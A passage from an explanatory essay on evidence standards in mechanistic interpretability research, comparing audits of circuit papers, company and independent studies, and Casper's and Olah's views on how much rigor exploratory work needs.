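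The paper also turns its checklist for minimal circuits into a simple tool that uses a language model to look for evidence on each item in an explanation. In a demonstration, a toy account of IOI satisfied most items but fell short on repeating the search from different starting points and on exploring what happens when two components are equally good candidates for removal. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that both are worth checking. But the tool assesses only the written explanation, so a paper that describes a weak baseline could do better than one with a good baseline that appears only in the code.

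Joshi and colleagues note that one of the strongly worded papers had held up in several independent replications. Their audit and the one by Lin and Liu are better evidence of incomplete reporting than of false findings. Readers often can't tell from a paper which alternatives its authors ruled out.

### Did company papers do better?

Company papers from the period used more models, computing time and data than the independent studies. Anthropic's induction heads study used 34 models, while most of the independent circuit studies in the table focused on one. OpenAI scored labels for every neuron in the largest GPT-2 and published the scores, most of which were poor. Publishing them makes cherry-picking much easier to detect.

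The company papers weren't clearly better at the kinds of check that independent studies lacked. Both Anthropic papers in Lin and Liu's sample, which present features from sparse autoencoders, received the worst rating on the questions about assumptions, falsifying tests and the use of test scores, as did ACDC. Two papers and one rater are too few to establish a difference in either direction.

The induction circuit did best of the four published circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests, but this result doesn't clearly favor company research. Shi and colleagues tested it in a toy model, where circuits are small and other components have less room to interfere. Redwood had also found, using causal scrubbing, that the standard account of induction heads was badly incomplete.

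Companies also produced some of the best criticism. Google researchers demonstrated the BERT illusion before most of the independent work began. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", from Anthropic, graded its evidence separately for small and large models, which was its clearest advantage and takes almost no extra work.

### How much to ask of exploratory work

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made one of the best-known cases for higher standards in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of forum posts from 2023. Casper complained that interpretability researchers too often relied on toy problems, hand-picked examples and their own intuition about whether an explanation looked right. Casper wanted them to judge methods by whether they help engineers with practical tasks, such as finding a flaw deliberately planted in a model. Because the planted flaw is known, researchers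 can check a method's answer against it rather than rely on how persuasive the explanation is.

Chris Olah, who led much of the early research on circuits and co-founded Anthropic, has argued that interpretability should borrow its standards from natural science instead of looking for a single score. *Zoom In* (2020), which he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI, compares the field to biology just after the invention of the microscope and suggests that researchers in a young field can make progress by describing what they see. The paper still calls for falsifiable claims. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

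In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Adam Jermyn added that some patterns have so much structure that chance is not a serious explanation, even without a formal test. The handful of frequencies in the modular addition networks is a good example, since researchers were right to see something systematic there before they had established how the networks use them.

The BERT study shows a limit of this argument. Annotators saw real patterns, but these were no more common for neurons than for random directions. Structure can therefore be good evidence that something needs explaining without supporting the proposed explanation over its rivals. Olah's position is strongest when researchers are choosing what to study, while Casper's is stronger once they have to judge the resulting explanations.

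Many independent researchers stated their confidence openly. Heimersheim and Janiak, for example, wrote that they believed they had identified most of the docstring circuit's core mechanics but had left several leads unexplored, so readers could see which part of the claim to rely on. But a statement of confidence can't replace a baseline, because researchers who haven't compared their circuit with a random one don't know how confident to be.

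If every check were required, a team with a weekend or a few months could easily spend all of it testing one circuit, and the field would have fewer circuits to compare. Joshi and colleagues and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* both say that their checklists are not meant to discourage exploration. Several of the missing checks take little extra work, however. Reporting the spread across prompts takes no extra runs of the model, and scoring 100 random circuits of the same size takes 100 repeats of a test that the researchers have already written.

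The more demanding checks become worth requiring once other people build on a result. For example, Conmy and colleagues graded ACDC against published circuits, so a search that correctly left out the unnecessary half of the greater-than circuit would have lost points for every connection it omitted.
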